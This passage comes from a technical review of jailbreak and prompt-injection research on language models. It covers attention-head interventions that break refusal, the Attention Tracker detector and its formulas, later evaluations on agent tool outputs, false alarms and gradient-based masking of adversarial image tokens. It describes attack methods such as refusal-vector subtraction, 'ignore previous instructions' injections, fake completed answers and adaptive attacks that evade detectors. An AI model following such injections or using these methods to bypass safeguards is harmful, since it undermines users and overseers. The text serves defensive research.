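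*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* chose heads by their contribution, and altering just eight of them made Llama-3-8B comply with 95.0% of requests and Llama-2-7B with 81.6%. The researchers subtracted a vector that pushed each head's output away from refusal, rather than setting the output to zero. This resembles adding content more than removing it, so the result fits the idea that a misleading signal does more harm than a missing one, but confirming that would require a run with the same heads set to zero. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also reports that switching off heads did not selectively remove refusal.

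The two interventions by Srivastava and Panda also differed in scale. The removal affected at most 20 heads, while the search for redirecting tokens targeted whole layers, which contained well over twice as many. A smaller trial that targeted only the top 20 heads succeeded on three of ten requests on Llama-3-8B and five of ten on Mistral-7B, which suggests that the difference in scale isn't the whole explanation. However, a search in the same trial that ignored attention and targeted only the reply succeeded on four of ten requests on Mistral-7B, so it isn't clear that redirecting attention made the difference on that model.

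Even a search aimed at 20 heads produces tokens that every other head can attend to. Because these tokens came before the request, they could also change the request's vectors. A cleaner comparison would keep the prompt fixed and edit the attention weights in chosen heads directly, moving weight from the system prompt to harmless filler in one run and to adversarial tokens in another. If filler also stopped the refusals, drawing attention away from the system prompt would be enough, whereas if only the adversarial tokens did, their content would matter.

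Gemma-2-9B still refused almost every request, although its measured attention to the system prompt fell by an average of 46%. On Llama-3-8B, every request that changed from refusal to compliance had a fall of more than 55%. But the attack's success rate on Gemma-2-9B stayed near zero even among the requests with the largest falls, which reached 80%.

Srivastava and Panda suggest that Gemma-2-9B is robust because its heads that attend to the system prompt are spread over 14 layers, so an attack on a few layers leaves most of them working. They treat this as an observation on three models, which also differ in their training data, tokenizers and safety training. Another possibility is that Gemma-2-9B detects harmful requests without much help from the system prompt. Measuring the refusal direction during these failed attacks would help distinguish the explanations, especially if the measurement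 separated the contributions of the system prompt, the request and the added tokens.

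## Attention shifts as a sign of prompt injection

A prompt injection can also draw a model's attention away from trusted text. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) called this the distraction effect and used it to build a prompt injection detector. Nearly all of the paper's injections are readable sentences, so the effect is not limited to strings found with gradients.

### The distraction effect

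In the earlier example of the film reviews with a hidden instruction, the user's request for a summary is the trusted instruction, and the page of reviews is the data. For each head $h$ in each layer $l$, Hung and colleagues add up the attention weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the tokens of the trusted instruction $I$:

$$A^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} a_i^{l,h}$$

On Llama-3-8B, an injection greatly reduced this sum in certain heads, mainly in the early and middle layers, and the attention weight moved to the injected instruction. Other heads did not show this effect.

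The simplest attack appends the new instruction to the data. Others first insert line breaks, tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, or supply a fake answer so that the original task looks finished. The strongest attack combines these tricks. Attacks with higher success rates drew more attention away from the trusted instruction, summed over all heads. The combined attack also adds the most text, which may explain part of the trend because attention is spread over more tokens. In a separate test, however, longer data only slightly lowered the selected heads' attention to the instruction.

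As with adversarial suffixes, some shift in attention is likely whenever an injection works, so these measurements don't show that the shift causes the model to abandon the original task.

### From heads to a detector

To choose its heads, Attention Tracker needs only a small set of artificial examples. The trusted instruction tells the model to say a random word, and the data are 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4. The injected versions are the same sentences followed by a demand to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head, the program calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $A^{l,h}(I)$ over the normal samples and over the injected ones. It keeps the head if

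$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{injected}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{injected}}$$

with $k = 4$ by default. The rule demands a wide gap between the two distributions, and a fall in the mean is not enough. The average of $A^{l,h}(I)$ over the heads that pass is the focus score, and the detector rejects any input whose focus score is below a chosen threshold.

Here is an example with two heads and invented numbers.

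| Attention to the trusted instruction | Head 1 | Head 2 | Focus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal samples, mean and standard deviation | 0.70, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.04 | – |
| Injected samples, mean and standard deviation | 0.20, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.05 | – |
| Normal mean minus 4 standard deviations | 0.62 | 0.34 | – |
| Injected mean plus 4 standard deviations | 0.32 | 0.30 | – |
| New page of reviews, no injection | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
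| New page of reviews, hidden instruction | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Both heads pass, since 0.62 is above 0.32 and 0.34 is above 0.30. With a threshold of 0.40, the detector accepts the first new page and rejects the second. If $k$ were 5, the limits for head 2 would be 0.30 and 0.35, and the program would drop that head.

On Llama-3-8B, the default rule kept about 0.3% of the heads. Using all the heads made the detector clearly worse, and so did setting $k$ to 5, which kept only about 0.1%.

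### The original scores

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen injected input than to a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, the detector scored 1.00 on Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 0.99 on Gemma-2-9B. On a public collection of injections from the company deepset, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Prompt-Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on a large set of attacks, scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on the deepset collection.

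The deepset collection contains no trusted instructions, so the researchers put "Say xxxxxx" in front of every input. They also tried 13 other openings on a small Qwen model. A meaningless string of letters gave an AUROC of 0.967 and "today is tuesday" gave 0.965, about the same as a real question. The detector therefore works even when the injection has no task to conflict with. It seems to respond to how strongly the data draw attention away from whatever text came before, which matters for false alarms.

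### Injections found by automatic search

Hung and colleagues mention gradient-optimized injections in their review of earlier work but test none, so the detector's near-perfect scores are for handwritten attacks. GCG suffixes in jailbreaks also draw attention away from the request, so the detector might catch some optimized injections, but this extrapolates from a different kind of attack.

Two later evaluations used harder attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a trial in which an attention tracker was tested on injections generated automatically by two methods. At a threshold that gave relatively few false alarms, the tracker caught some of the attacks from one method but did poorly on those from the other. In the same trial, a separate classifier, ShieldGemma, did better and raised no false alarms. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses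 against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found Attention Tracker ineffective against existing attacks in some scenarios and largely ineffective against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defence. In experiments by Pandya and colleagues, attacks optimized against attention also defeated some defences that rely on training the model, with success rates of up to 70%.

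### Tool outputs in an agent

An agent is a model that calls tools, reads what they return and acts on it. Its inputs are longer and less tidy than a single sentence followed by an attack. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, October 2026) tests whether heads chosen on the artificial sentences still work on agent inputs. It uses the same five models as Hung and colleagues, and three agent datasets. AgentDojo hides injections in the results of tool calls during tasks such as banking, InjecAgent covers a range of other tools, and LLMail-Inject consists of attack emails from a competition.

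The focus score they used differs from the published formula but matches the detector's public code:

$$\text{FS}^{l,h} = \frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I) + A^{l,h}(D)}$$

Here $D$ is the data. The ratio ignores weight on other tokens, so a change in the weight on, for example, an attention sink at the start of the prompt doesn't by itself change the score. The score still measures attention weights rather than what the tokens contribute.

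Kawasaki and Lee also replaced the plain average with a trained classifier, AttnDA, which gives each head its own weight. Leaving out a small correction for stability, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{injected}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{normal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{injected}}}$$

and the score is the weighted sum of the heads' focus scores. In the example above, $w$ is about −385 for head 1 and −98 for head 2, so the more reliable head counts about four times as much. A head that attends more to the trusted instruction under attack gets a positive weight, whereas the original rule discards it.

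The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. "Artificial" means the program chose heads or weights using the artificial sentences, and "same source" means it used other examples from the dataset being tested.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, artificial | AttnDA, artificial | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
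| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The original result on deepset held up, but the original detector performed close to chance on AgentDojo. Better training data and the new classifier each helped little there on their own, but together they raised the score to 0.94.

Kawasaki and Lee attribute the loss mainly to long, structured tool outputs. On Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of clean and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them. On Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads attended more to the trusted instruction when an AgentDojo input contained an injection. These heads held 27% of the classifier's total squared weight, compared with 1.3% for such heads on deepset. A rule that keeps only heads whose attention to the trusted instruction falls therefore discards much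 of the available evidence on AgentDojo, even with the right training data.

*Heads of Security* (2026) gives another reason not to expect every head to shift attention in the same direction. It adds learned gates to a model's attention to make the model more resistant to injections. Most heads then shift attention away from untrusted content, but a minority shift towards it and seem to help the model recognize the injection.

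The AgentDojo figures come from only 51 samples, which Kawasaki and Lee split between training and testing. Their 95% interval for the score of 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 1.00, so the improvement over 0.62 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The improvement also required training on examples from AgentDojo, because the classifier scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on one of the other three datasets. Training on AgentDojo and testing on the others worked better, with scores of 0.81 to 0.86, which suggests that the classifier had learned more than patterns specific to one benchmark.

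AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs within a dataset, so a detector can score well on two datasets and still need a different threshold for each. *AttnTrace* (2025) notes that Attention Tracker's best threshold changes with context length, and chooses one by searching on a separate validation set. The paper also flags a whole context if any chunk has a low focus score. Scoring chunks separately keeps a short injection from getting lost in a long document, but it also gives a harmless document more chances to trigger an alarm.

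### Injections that fail

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They tested each model on 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. Because a model can process an injection without following it, they had another language model judge whether each reply had followed the injection. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. Each AUROC below compares one group of attacks with the harmless inputs.

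| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the trusted task (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| State before the reply, trained to spot exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Resemblance of the untrusted text to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attack-related concepts in the internal state (J-Lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
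| State at the last token, trained to spot injected prompts (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at catching successful attacks on both models, but it was much weaker on failed ones. Over all attacks, it scored 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. These overall scores depend heavily on the share of attacks that succeeded. Most failed, and the detector would have scored higher on a set with more successes.

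Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens detect the model's recognition of an attack, which may be strongest when the attack is blatant and the model rejects it. Attention Tracker is closer to measuring whether the untrusted text influences the reply, so it has little to detect if a failed injection draws little attention.

The successful and failed attacks were different texts, however, and may have differed in wording or length. Gupta and Tembey also strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that presents the injected instruction as authoritative, and replaced the originals with the strengthened versions that succeeded. These strengthened versions made up 41% of the successes on Gemma but 7% on Qwen. Since the gap between successful and failed attacks was about the same on both models, the added sentence is unlikely to explain it.

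Attention can also reveal failed injections if the detector is trained to detect them. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on attention patterns and reports essentially perfect detection of injections in its own setting, with almost no false alarms. According to Gupta and Tembey, these probes' scores predicted only moderately well which attacks would succeed (0.707), while a probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

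Whether an operator needs to detect failed injections depends on the purpose. A failed injection does no immediate harm, so a detector that misses it may be good enough for blocking bad replies. Such a detector is less useful for finding contaminated pages, because another model might follow the same instruction.

### False alarms

A harmless document can also draw attention away from the user's request. Suppose the page of film reviews includes an instruction that helps with the summary, such as "Read the review of the director's cut first, since the others refer to it". If it lowered the attention of the two heads in the example to 0.46 and 0.26, the focus score would be 0.36 and the detector would reject the page.

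*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant whose grammar tool returns advice such as "simplify complex sentences". A detector that treats all instructions in the data as hostile would mistake this advice for an injection. The paper instead uses a classifier with three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. The classifier's input is the attention from the data's tokens to the trusted instruction, in every head and layer. This attention is weakest when the data contain a conflicting instruction. The three-class version also caught conflicting instructions better than a two-class version. The researchers think this is because helpful and hostile instructions can have similar wording, so training needs to separate them explicitly.

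A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. In their 2025 evaluation of defences, Jia and colleagues found that detectors with high scores often still had substantial rates of false alarms or missed attacks at a fixed threshold. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If 10 pages in 10,000 contain an injection and a detector catches nine of them while flagging 5% of the harmless pages, it raises about 500 false alarms, or about 55 for every injection it catches.

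False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read several tool outputs per task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors, though not attention-based ones, on harmless tool outputs and found false-alarm rates from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. An attention-based detector needs the same test, since its false-alarm rate on ordinary text may be a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs.

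### Access to the attention weights

People who use a closed model through a company's service cannot see its attention weights. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the developer could publish only the focus score. A published score would also give attackers something to optimize against.

Even someone who runs an open model may have trouble getting its attention weights. Hung and colleagues say the detector needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes these weights anyway. But the fast attention programs in common use don't return the full table of weights, so Gupta and Tembey had to use a slower kind. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing the weights for an input of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a classifier that uses the model's internal vectors needed 2.2. The table grows with the square of the input's length,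 so the problem is worse for agents, which have long inputs. Since the detector uses only the weights from the last token, a program that kept just those could avoid most of the extra memory use, but Kawasaki and Lee leave this to future work.

Some newer models also have fewer attention weights to read. Qwen3.6 uses full attention in only one of every four layers, so Gupta and Tembey could search only those layers for suitable heads.

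### Masking the responsible tokens

Gradients can also help a defender find the tokens behind an attack. *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence for models that read images as well as text. These models turn an image into a sequence of vectors called image tokens. An attacker can change the pixels slightly so that the model gives a chosen reply. The researchers blanked out one short run of image tokens at a time and found that this usually made little difference, but that blanking certain runs sharply reduced the attack's success.

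Their method finds these tokens without knowing what reply the attacker wants. The model first computes $\mathbf{h}_1$, the last-layer vector from which it predicts the first token of the reply. A backward pass then gives each image token $j$, with embedding $e_j$, a score for how strongly it affects the length of that vector:

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 \rVert \big\rVert$$

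The program sets the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens to zero before the model generates its reply. The score reflects more than attention weights because the gradient covers every path through the network. Like suppressing strong contributions in jailbreaks, this method does not require knowing in advance which tokens are adversarial.

The defence cut the average success rate of one family of attacks on three models from between 91% and 99.6% to less than 2%. Scores on ordinary image tasks hardly changed, and the average response time rose from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds. The defence was weaker when the attacker's reply began with the same token as the model's normal reply. Of these attacks, 24.6% still succeeded, compared with 30.9% when the researchers used the gradient of the first token's probability instead.

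These results are for images, which contain many redundant tokens. In a short text, the most influential 5% might include a word such as "not", and deleting it could reverse the meaning of a harmless request. Zhang and colleagues leave other kinds of input and attackers who adapt to the defence to future work. Such an attacker might spread an attack's influence over more tokens than the method masks.
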